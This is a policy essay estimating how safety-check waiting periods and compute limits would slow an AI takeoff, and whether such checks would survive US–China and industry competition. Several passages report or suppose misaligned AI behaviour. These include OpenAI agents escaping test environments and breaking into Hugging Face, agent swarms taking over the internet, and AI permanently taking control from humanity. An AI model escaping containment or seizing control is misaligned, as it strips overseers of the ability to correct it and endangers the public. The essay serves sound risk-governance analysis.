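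Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also create a regulator but sets no binding federal safety standards, so it has no fixed wait like those Amodei and Patel propose.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after it became law. The new regulator might need that time to hire people who understand frontier models and to decide how to test the models. But if models' time horizons double every four months, they would grow more than twentyfold in that period. If the draft had become law on 1 January 2027, most of its requirements would first apply in July 2028, to models several generations beyond those available when it was drafted.

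## Calculating the slowdown

The slowdown from a waiting period depends on how long the takeoff would last without one. Nobody has seen a takeoff yet, so estimates of its length come from mathematical models.

### How long a takeoff might last without a rule

The most detailed forecast is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which divides the automation of AI research into three stages. In the first, AI takes over all of a company's coding. In the second, it matches the best human researchers in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. In the third, AI systems no longer need human help and improve themselves until they reach superintelligence. The forecasters count an AI as superintelligent if, at virtually all intellectual tasks, its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the typical professional.

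Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gives a 30% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance of doing so in under three years. The model alone gives 26% and 43%. Lifland thinks the model leaves out some things that would speed up a takeoff, such as AI systems helping to design and make chips.

As AI gets better at choosing experiments, it learns more from each one, but the remaining ideas also get harder to find. With the forecasters' median guesses, the growing difficulty slightly outweighs the gain from better choices. If those choices were the only source of progress, each doubling of AI's boost to research would take 20% longer than the one before. But in 38% of the simulations each doubling comes faster than the last, and a growing supply of chips speeds up progress further.

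An August revision, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), accounts for the time it takes to train a new model before anyone can benefit from a better algorithm, which slows takeoffs somewhat. One forecaster also suspects that real research has slow steps that no model includes, and so assumes a takeoff of at least six months in a quarter of the simulations. All the forecasts assume that companies move as fast as technically feasible, so they are a suitable baseline for calculating how much delay a safety rule would add.

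The forecasts are sensitive to guesses, though. The original model has 33 parameters, and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing only the one that governs whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially could move fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and predicts that AI will do over 99% of AI research by late 2032. The August revision gives most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers instead of to time horizons, so it should depend less on that one guess.

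In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of chips stayed the same. They compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort had to grow to improve it. Suppose software became four times as efficient while research effort doubled. If AI did all the research, the same chips could then run four times as many AI researchers, who would make the next improvement sooner. If software became only 1.5 times as efficient, each round of improvement would take longer than the last.

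Eth and Davidson find that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. For example, image-recognition software in 2017 needed only an eighteenth of the computing power that 2012 software needed to get the same results. They conclude that the first AI able to automate all AI research could lead to far more capable AI within months, even without more chips. But their evidence comes from human researchers, who had a rapidly growing supply of chips for their experiments.

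### How limited computing power could slow it

A company with a million AI researchers and no spare chips would have a lot of ideas and no way to test them. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes this objection precise with a formula that economists use for labour and machinery:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is computing power and *L* is research labour, all measured relative to today. The parameter ρ describes how well labour can replace computing power. If ρ is negative, extra labour eventually stops helping. With computing power fixed at 1, the pace can't exceed 2^(−1/ρ), however much labour is added.

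Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15. That would limit software progress to between two and 100 times its current pace. One estimate for American manufacturing is −0.4, which gives a limit of about six times.

Forethought thinks AI research is more flexible than manufacturing and ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which puts the limit at 32 or higher. One reason is that the economists' data typically cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to machinery, while a takeoff could increase AI labour many thousands of times. The data also show the effect of hiring more factory workers, not of making workers much smarter. And better algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips, whereas extra workers don't make a factory's machines faster.

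Forethought argues that experiments close in size to the largest training runs aren't essential to software progress. The number of these experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, but software progress didn't slow down. This is Forethought's reply to the possible objection that only such experiments are informative and that better algorithms don't provide more of them.

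This reply is fairly convincing about the past, but it doesn't rule out a bottleneck when AI labour is thousands of times more plentiful. Forethought itself put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at only 10–40%. It defined one as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) within a year, without more hardware. So limited computing power could well prevent the most extreme takeoffs, but it would still allow research to run several times faster than now.

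### Six generations with a wait after each

As an illustration, suppose a takeoff consists of six generations and each new model doubles the speed of research. The first generation takes six months to develop, and the others take 3, 1.5, 0.75, 0.38 and 0.19 months. Without a rule, the takeoff lasts 11.8 months. That is faster than Lifland considers most likely, but well within the range he takes seriously.

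Now suppose the developer has to wait after finishing each model before using it for research, and the takeoff ends when the wait for the sixth model ends. The table gives results for three waits: 14 days, from Anthropic's commitment; 75 days, the middle of the range Amodei proposes for a law; and ten months, the average delay device makers reported for 510(k) clearance.

| Wait after each model | Takeoff if research stops during waits | Takeoff if research continues with older models |
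|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8 months | 11.8 months |
| 14 days | 14.6 months | 13.4 months |
| 75 days | 26.6 months | 18.9 months |
| Ten months | 72 months | 34 months |

If research stops during each wait, six waits of 75 days add 14.8 months to the original 11.8. Few developers would leave their researchers and chips idle for 75 days, so 14.8 months is an upper bound on the delay that waits of this length could cause by themselves.

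The last column assumes that the developer keeps working with the best model it is allowed to use. With a 75-day wait, it finishes the first model after six months but can't use it for research until month 8.5. In the meantime, it starts on the second model with the older AI, which works half as fast, and completes 41% of the work. It then uses the first model to finish the rest in less than two months, by month 10.2. If it had stopped work during the wait, it would have finished in month 11.5.

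Later in the takeoff, a developer can build a new model before the wait for the previous one is over. When the sixth model is ready, the fourth and fifth are still waiting, and the developer is doing its research with the third. The regulator would have to examine three models at once. The rule adds 7.1 months, a little under half of the upper bound.

How close a real takeoff would be to the upper bound depends on how much better each new model is. If a new model made research only 10% faster than the old one did, as might happen early on, the developer would lose about a week of progress during a 75-day wait. If the new model could do an essential research step that the old one couldn't, the developer would lose most of the 75 days.

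In the calculation for older models, 60-day waits make the developer finish the sixth model just under four months late. This is close to Gould and Bostock's estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. The agreement is partly luck, because the six generations and the doubling of speed are invented. But it suggests that 60-day waits are more likely to cause a delay of a few months than the full year that six of them add up to.

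A fixed wait adds proportionally more time at the end of a takeoff than at the beginning. Without a rule, the last three generations take 1.3 months. With 75-day waits, they take 8.7 months if research stops during the waits and 3.5 months if it continues. The AI Futures Project similarly expects its proposed nine-month wait to allow faster progress than limits on computing power would at first, and slower progress once the models are more capable. That is probably better, because the extra months would come when they are most useful.

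### When the assumptions change

If every generation in the illustration took three times as long to develop, the takeoff would last 35 months without a rule, instead of 11.8. Six 75-day waits would still add at most 14.8 months, but that would lengthen the takeoff by 42% instead of 125%.

Limited computing power changes the illustration only slightly. If research could reach at most six times its starting speed, as in the manufacturing estimate, no generation would take less than about a month. The takeoff without a rule would then take 13.5 months instead of 11.8. The difference is small because the first two generations take most of the time, and the limit doesn't apply until after them.

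The length of the check and the developer's response to it make a bigger difference. The table starts from the 75-day wait with no research during it and changes one thing at a time.

| What changes | Length of the takeoff |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.6 months |
| The check takes half as long for each new generation | 16.7 months |
| The same, except that 30 days of every check can't get any shorter | 20.6 months |
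| The developer takes three larger steps instead of six | 21.6 months |
| One check in three fails | 40 months on average |

AI could speed up an alignment check by writing tests, running them and reading the results. If the check gets faster at the same rate as research, it always takes 41% as long as development, and every stage of the takeoff becomes 41% longer. The rule then no longer has a larger effect at the end, when it would be most useful. If the developer also keeps working with older models while it waits, the takeoff lasts only 14.3 months, about ten weeks longer than with no rule.

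This would require the regulator to trust AI with much of the checking. The regulator can't reasonably rely on the latest model to check itself, and the older models that have already passed are less capable than the one under examination. A government could reasonably require people to read certain results themselves, which would stop the check from speeding up indefinitely.

Some tests also take time no matter how clever the tester is. METR's study of Anthropic took 78 days, partly because METR had to find out from employees how they used the models. A test of whether a model stays honest throughout a long project can't finish before the project does. In the illustration with a 30-day minimum, that minimum accounts for two-thirds of all the time spent on checks. Most of the wait for the Covid-19 vaccines also came from steps that nobody could speed up.

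A developer facing six waits might prefer to combine generations to have fewer of them. In this illustration, its best plan is to build the first model, then the third, then the sixth. This leaves only three waits, but development takes 14.3 months instead of 11.8 because the developer loses the help of the three models it skips. With 14-day waits, combining generations would save about a week at most, so developers would have little reason to do it.

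With 75-day waits and three large steps, the regulator would go straight from reviewing the third model to reviewing one that speeds up research eight times as much. The rule could avoid this jump by also covering models partway through training, as annawang proposes.

A check can slow a takeoff far more than a wait alone if some models fail it. The 40-month figure assumes that each failure adds two months of repairs and another 75-day check, and that the repaired model also has a one in three chance of failing. The takeoff includes three failures on average, which add more than 13 months in total. Two months is an optimistic guess based on how soon OpenAI had a replacement for the model it dropped after alignment tests in September. If nobody knew how to repair a model, the delay would last until someone worked it out, as with the weakened bacteria of the 1970s.

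With the same nominal 75-day check, the result in this illustration therefore ranges from about 14 months to well over three years. Lawmakers could remove some of this uncertainty in advance by deciding whether the 75 days is a minimum and what happens when a model fails. They have much less influence over how useful the older models are while the developer waits.

### Published estimates of limits on computing power

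Most published estimates of a deliberate slowdown concern limits on computing power, not waiting periods. Their models are much more detailed than the illustration but are subject to the same uncertainty about takeoffs.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that from January 2027 companies use no more than 15% of their computing power to make models more capable. It roughly estimates that this would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. The 15% would have to cover experiments, producing training data, training more capable models and any internal use of AI that supports this work. In the paper's example, a company currently spends 64% of its computing power on capability research, so the cap would cut that to less than a quarter of its current level.

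A cap like this starts slowing research before a takeoff begins, so much of the year would probably come from a later start. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more lasting agreement. They also admit that the definition of capability research has many unclear cases. For example, the AI Futures Project's own cap would nominally leave 5% for capability research, but when the group modelled the cap's effects, it assumed that the required safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% would.

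Simulations with the AI Futures Model suggest that cutting a company's computing power for research to a tenth during the takeoff would make progress about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. A one-year takeoff would then take about six years. In the illustration, slowing progress that much would require a ten-month halt after every model.

Progress slows by less than a factor of ten because the company keeps the models it already has and still finds better algorithms, which make the remaining chips more productive. The simulations treat all training as one continuous run, so the company never has to start again with a tenth of the chips. If some advances require training a new model from scratch, the estimated slowdown may be too low.

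Growth in computing power could also slow without safety requirements. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a computing project and using it. If the trend at the time had continued, a company would have had a trillion-dollar cluster of chips around 2030. Longer lead times would delay that to about 2035.

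*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in computing power would affect AI's abilities. In the paper's model, an AI system's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need computing power. If computing power grows half as fast, both sources of progress grow half as fast, so a time horizon that had been doubling every four months would double every eight.

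They tested part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose different sizes use nearly the same algorithms. The relationship between computing power and time horizon was roughly what the theory predicts, though it flattened somewhat for the largest models. Using OpenAI's projections of its spending, they forecast that AI would reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. If AI had to succeed 80% of the time instead of half, the delay would be seven years.

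These long delays are a poor guide to a takeoff because the calculation rules out one driven by software. It assumes that more AI researchers can't speed up progress without more chips. The dates also assume the old seven-month doubling time. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, AI will reach a one-month horizon around the middle of 2027, two years earlier than even in the forecast without a slowdown.

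In all the estimates, a limit on computing power still slows progress by a smaller proportion than the cut itself, unless computing power is the only thing that matters. A waiting period, by contrast, does little to slow developers if chips are the main bottleneck, because a developer with an older model can then run nearly as many useful experiments as one with the latest model. A government that didn't know whether chips were the main bottleneck would have a good reason to use both measures.

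### What happens when the restriction ends

A slowdown can leave an overhang of chips or ideas that companies couldn't fully use while the restriction lasted. felipecalerof's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* gives the example of a six-month pause on large training runs. Chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, so progress is faster for a while afterwards and makes up some of the delay. If the dangerous stage of AI development comes during this catch-up period, there is less time to deal with it than there would have been without the pause.

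The post recommends a slowdown that starts before the dangerous stage and continues through it, with limits that rise gradually so that less overhang builds up. A larger overhang makes any limit harder to enforce, because more companies can afford to break it and each has more to gain from doing so.

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement between the United States and China, would create a very large overhang, because the two countries would pause most progress in AI software around 2030 but keep building chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates what would happen if the agreement then collapsed. Computing power would have grown about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would once have taken a year would therefore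 be 25 times faster after a collapse in 2033, taking two weeks, and about 600 times faster after a collapse in 2040, taking less than a day.

Unused algorithms would make the problem worse. Companies under Plan A could study new methods but would have to publish them, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could start using all the forbidden methods almost immediately. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to attempt an intelligence explosion, so more of them would need to be monitored.

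Plan A tries to prevent this by putting American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where each country could easily destroy the other's. Forethought doubts that either government would notice a breach quickly enough, or go through with the threat if it did. A government that destroyed its rival's data centres would lose its own as well, and the rival might already have copied its best models elsewhere.

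Forethought prefers to stop building chips and let software improve slowly, which would leave less unused computing power. It accepts that this approach has drawbacks. Progress through software might depend on models whose reasoning people can't follow, while with plenty of chips, companies can run large models that reason in readable text. Software is also easier to steal. Still, a government that begins by limiting chips can allow more later, whereas few governments would agree to destroy trillions of dollars' worth of existing chips.

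A waiting period of a few months would create far less of an overhang than Plan A. Suppose the government in the earlier illustration drops its 75-day rule once the fourth model has finished its wait, when development is ten months behind where it would have been without the rule. The last two generations would normally take 17 days. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's stock of computing power has been growing about 2.2 times a year, so the company would have nearly twice as many chips at this stage as it would have had without the rule. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, the extra chips would cut the 17 days to about 11. Society would lose about six days in the final stage but keep the ten months it had already gained.

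While the rule is in force, extra chips do little to offset the delay, because they can speed up research but can't shorten a fixed wait. The danger is that a government might keep the rule through the early generations and then drop it when the models are most capable. The developer could also have newer models waiting by then, which it could start using the same day.

The main reply to worries about overhang is that researchers can use the extra time to make AI safer. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which a takeoff at full speed would last 18 months and carry a 75% risk that AI permanently takes control from humanity. It supposes that good risk assessments and a slower pace could reduce the risk to around 40%. The group hopes for this reduction, but nobody has measured either risk.

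Forethought largely accepts this reply for people who think the risk is already extreme. If an explosion at normal speed would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster one can't be much worse. But if the risk was only 10%, and limited computing power would have prevented the explosion, a stockpile of chips could create a new danger. The value of Plan A therefore depends partly on whether chips are a serious bottleneck, which is one of the least certain parts of the takeoff models.

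A company could also do more safety research without delaying capabilities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without changing when capabilities arrive. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

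The regulator in Gan's model can delay each new capability only by a limited amount, so that result doesn't show that slowing down is nearly worthless. The model also assumes that more computing power reliably produces useful safety knowledge. If safety researchers mainly need time to see how a new AI system behaves, extra chips would be a poor substitute for a longer check.

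## Would AI safety checks survive competition?

A 75-day wait slows a takeoff only if the government still enforces it when the most capable models arrive. By then, both the companies that have to wait and their government may fear losing to rivals that don't have to. No government has yet had to defend such a rule for AI, but leading AI companies have written down what they would do with their own safety commitments if a rival were less careful.

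### What the companies have promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the safeguards the company requires for models with certain dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If another developer builds or releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It would first have to confirm rigorously that the other developer had done this, and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and stay more careful than the other developer.

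OpenAI's reason is that its safeguards protect the world less once somebody else has released a dangerous system. This makes sense for deliberate misuse, because a terrorist who can get help from an unprotected model doesn't need to get around OpenAI's safeguards. It makes much less sense for alignment. If one model has a 10% chance of escaping human control, adding a second with the same independent chance raises the chance of at least one escape to 19%. The condition about overall risk should therefore stop OpenAI from weakening its alignment checks, but OpenAI itself would decide whether the condition was met.

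If several companies adopted the same clause, each could weaken its safeguards until they were only slightly better than those of the most careless developer.

Anthropic has changed its commitments more than this. Its original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose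 the ability to do safety research.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers or whose help has doubled the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is being careful, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

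Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when a check would be under the most pressure. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. This could matter soon, because METR already estimates Anthropic's pace at about twice what it was.

In February, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change besides competition. It said its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Laboratory studies of biological risk took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic also said that governments were more interested in competitiveness than safety, and that one company may be unable to put some of the strictest safeguards in place alone.

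Anthropic had learned that its commitment was hard to carry out, but not that the danger was smaller than it had feared, so the change looks more like erosion than learning about the risk. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

People disagree about how firm Anthropic's old promise was. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe it as a commitment to pause. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that it bound the company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider such commitments by AI companies worthless.

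In May 2025, Anthropic introduced the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that its old policy required, and it has kept them. It says their cost was reasonable. Voluntary checks seem to survive when they burden a company little, but a check that slowed a takeoff substantially would be a significant burden on a company whose rivals didn't have to follow it.

### How far ahead the United States is

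A law that made all American companies wait could remove the pressure they put on each other, but it could not bind Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project estimates that American models are about four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped completely.

Chinese developers would need longer than the current lead to catch up, because they get much of their progress from American developers. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers to a huge number of questions. Chinese developers also use algorithms that Americans discovered. If American progress stopped, they would soon run out of new things to copy.

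These estimates imply that China would progress at between a third and two-thirds of the current American speed if it had no new American work to copy. At the middle of that range, China would need a year to match six months of American progress, so the United States could slow down by a third and still progress faster than China could alone. In practice, Chinese developers would continue copying, which would keep them close behind but couldn't by itself put them ahead.

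The waiting periods under discussion would use up only part of the lead. Lifland projects that waits of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Even five months is less than half of the year that China would need to catch up during a complete halt. A rule that delayed American developers by a year would use up the entire lead.

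Copying also gives governments a reason to care whether a check comes before public release or before the developer's own research use. Distillation requires access to a model, so a check before public release delays the copiers too. Patel's proposal puts public release 90 days before the developer's research use. During those 90 days, a Chinese company could distil the model or use it for research, while the American company that built it could not.

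A rival can steal an AI model before its release. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out a foreign government's spies, so rushing to build a superhuman AI could give China one almost immediately afterwards. Slowing down while improving security might therefore lengthen the American lead. Anthropic suggests that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped both distillation and the evasion of export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping others from copying its models, but if its estimate is right, such a lead would leave much more time for safety checks.

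### Whether more chips could make up for the delay

In a paper for Forethought, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the lead of a few months matters less than the roughly nine-to-one American advantage in computing power. A leading American company has around 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. Research speed therefore grows roughly with the square root of computing power, so a company needs about four times as much computing power to do research twice as fast.

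On these figures, an American company could match the speed of Chinese research with a fraction of its own chips and use the rest for safety research, security or serving paying customers.

The United States would also have an advantage if the two countries' models were equally good, because it could run about nine times as many copies. Suppose China had one unit of computing power and the United States had nine, and each used half a unit for research. The United States would have eight and a half units left, 17 times as much as China. Parrack thinks the United States could then run several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker and still have more AI workers in the rest of the economy.

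Parrack adds that a company that goes more slowly might not lose much time, because accidents cause delays too. In the summer, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A more careful company might have avoided some of these delays, but nobody knows how many.

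The chip argument works better for a limit on computing power than for a waiting period, because extra chips can't shorten a fixed wait. In the earlier illustration, an American developer with no rule completes a takeoff in 11.8 months. A Chinese developer with no rule, starting from the same point but taking 1.9 times as long, would need 22.4 months.

| Wait after each American model | American takeoff, research continues | American takeoff, research stops | Chinese takeoff, no waits |
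|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 13.4 months | 14.6 months | 22.4 months |
| 75 days | 18.9 months | 26.6 months | 22.4 months |
| Ten months | 34 months | 72 months | 22.4 months |

With 75-day waits, the American developer still finishes first if it keeps working with older models. If it has to stop work during each wait, it finishes about four months behind, so it would need to start with most of the current lead to finish first. With ten-month waits, it would lose in either case. These results assume that the Chinese developer can't copy the American models as they appear.

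Parrack considers three objections to relying on chips. One is that China might pool its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate. If five American companies had equal shares of the nation's chips, each would have only 1.8 times as many chips as a single project with all of China's. Each company's research would be about a third faster than China's instead of nearly twice as fast.

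Export controls might also fail. If the national chip advantage shrank from 9:1 to 3:1, and each leading company's advantage shrank in proportion, American research would be only about 8% faster. An American government that relied on its chip advantage to offset a slowdown would therefore have to keep enforcing the controls for as long as the slowdown lasted.

The remaining objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies could speed up again if China were about to overtake them. That works only if the government knows how good China's unreleased models are. In the illustration, the slower Chinese developer would take only about two and a half months to get through the last three generations, so a government that noticed three months late could miss all three.

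### The campaign to slow down and its opponents

American companies face pressure to slow down as well as to go faster. By late 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement asking the US government to help develop the tools for a slowdown. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several founders of Anthropic. *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, added that slowing down works only if countries do it together.

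In September Amodei went further and called for a slowdown to begin. His reasons were that AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting such evaluators. He noted that some agreements between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

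When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the AI race, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf is suspicious of letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was in the lead at the time. A leading company could benefit from a rule that stopped others from catching up, but the waiting period Amodei later proposed would usually hold back the leader first, because it would apply to models significantly more capable than existing ones.

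Competition for staff can also make companies more careful. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He is describing his own company's strategy, so he may overrate it. But AI companies compete fiercely for researchers, many of whom have now said publicly that they want the option of slowing down.

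The US government has relied mostly on voluntary commitments. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to have strong internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord says these steps could later become law, but none of them makes a company wait before using a model.

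Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the danger. The accord could still help a later law, because a government would need outside auditors to enforce a rule on internal use.

People who oppose slowing down emphasise what the country would lose. Trump said on the day of the accord that he would "never stifle the growth" of a technology bigger than the industrial revolution. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Investment in data centres has sped up the economy and lifted the stock market. Even Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, a great many people would die because of a year's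 delay.

Trump's other argument is that the United States and China are in a race with no second place. But he also says that the United States is "leading by a lot", which suggests it could slow down and still stay ahead. The argument is stronger if the lead is small and whoever builds the most powerful AI first gains a permanent advantage. The AI Futures Project estimates the lead at four to eight months, which fits that version better than Trump's.

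The president's position has since softened. In November, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China.

In September the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, although Trump said he hadn't wanted to cooperate much because the US was ahead. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), he said after meeting President Xi in November that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. An incident channel could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but it wouldn't slow either country's research.

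An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai concludes that the kind of conditional pause Anthropic has discussed would need both the United States and China to take part. It also treats the idea as part of Anthropic's long-term effort to position itself, so at least some Chinese experts doubt the company's motives.

Other critics think the proposed domestic rules are far too weak. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead is far too short for this. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could gain at most about a year by slowing down alone, whereas an international agreement could gain years or even decades. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China refused, American companies would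 resume as slowly as they could without losing.

Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland doubts that the extra year or two Amodei hopes for would be enough to learn how to align a superintelligent AI. The current American lead might be nearly long enough if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, a domestic rule could work as intended and still not provide enough time.

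### What the historical cases suggest for AI

In the historical cases, the size of a company's gain from weaker rules seemed to matter most, and for AI that gain is enormous. Karpf mentions that Anthropic has talked of a potential $30 trillion market. As with Boeing and Airbus, the gain would go to particular companies that could lose customers to particular rivals. This strongly suggests that competition would erode AI safety checks. A law that bound every American developer equally would weaken the pressure, because none of them could get ahead while another waited, but the fear of falling behind China would remain. That fear would probably grow during a takeoff, when a few months' lead could mean a much larger difference in capability.

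AI research is hard to move abroad, which makes the rule more likely to survive, at least for now. Researchers can emigrate and anyone can copy code, but a company can't quickly rebuild its data centres in another country. The American advantage in chips also means few other places could support the same research. But Trump has suggested that local opposition could force data centres overseas, so threats to leave may still influence politicians even if companies would struggle to carry them out.

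A breach of a check on model releases would be easy to notice because releases are public. Internal use is hidden, which suggests that checks on it would erode. Evaluators inside the companies could largely solve this problem within the United States. An agreement with China would need similar access in both countries, and neither government is likely to welcome the other's inspectors into its most valuable laboratories.

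Most people whom an unsafe AI might harm don't know they are at risk, like the passengers on the 737 MAX, which also suggests that safety checks would erode. Patients waiting for an AI-designed cure would be much easier to identify, and they could campaign against a safety check, as people with AIDS did against slow drug reviews. A serious accident could reverse the pressure to weaken checks, as the two crashes did for Boeing. The Hugging Face attack has already had a smaller effect of this kind on Amodei.

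Most of these features suggest that competition would eventually weaken an AI check, but a takeoff might end before that happened. The historical rules mostly took several years to loosen, and even the fastest change, in the evidence required for new drugs, took about a year. With 75-day waits, the takeoff in the illustration lasts between 19 and 27 months. A law that took effect just before a takeoff would have a reasonable chance of lasting through most of it, although a frightened government could repeal the law much faster.

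A law passed long before a takeoff would give its opponents more time to weaken or repeal it. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause after 29 months, before reaching the capability levels at which it expected the commitment to be hardest to keep. A fixed waiting period would also be harder to weaken quietly than an alignment check, because everyone would notice if a government cut the wait from 75 days to 30, whereas officials could lower the standard for passing the check without changing the law.
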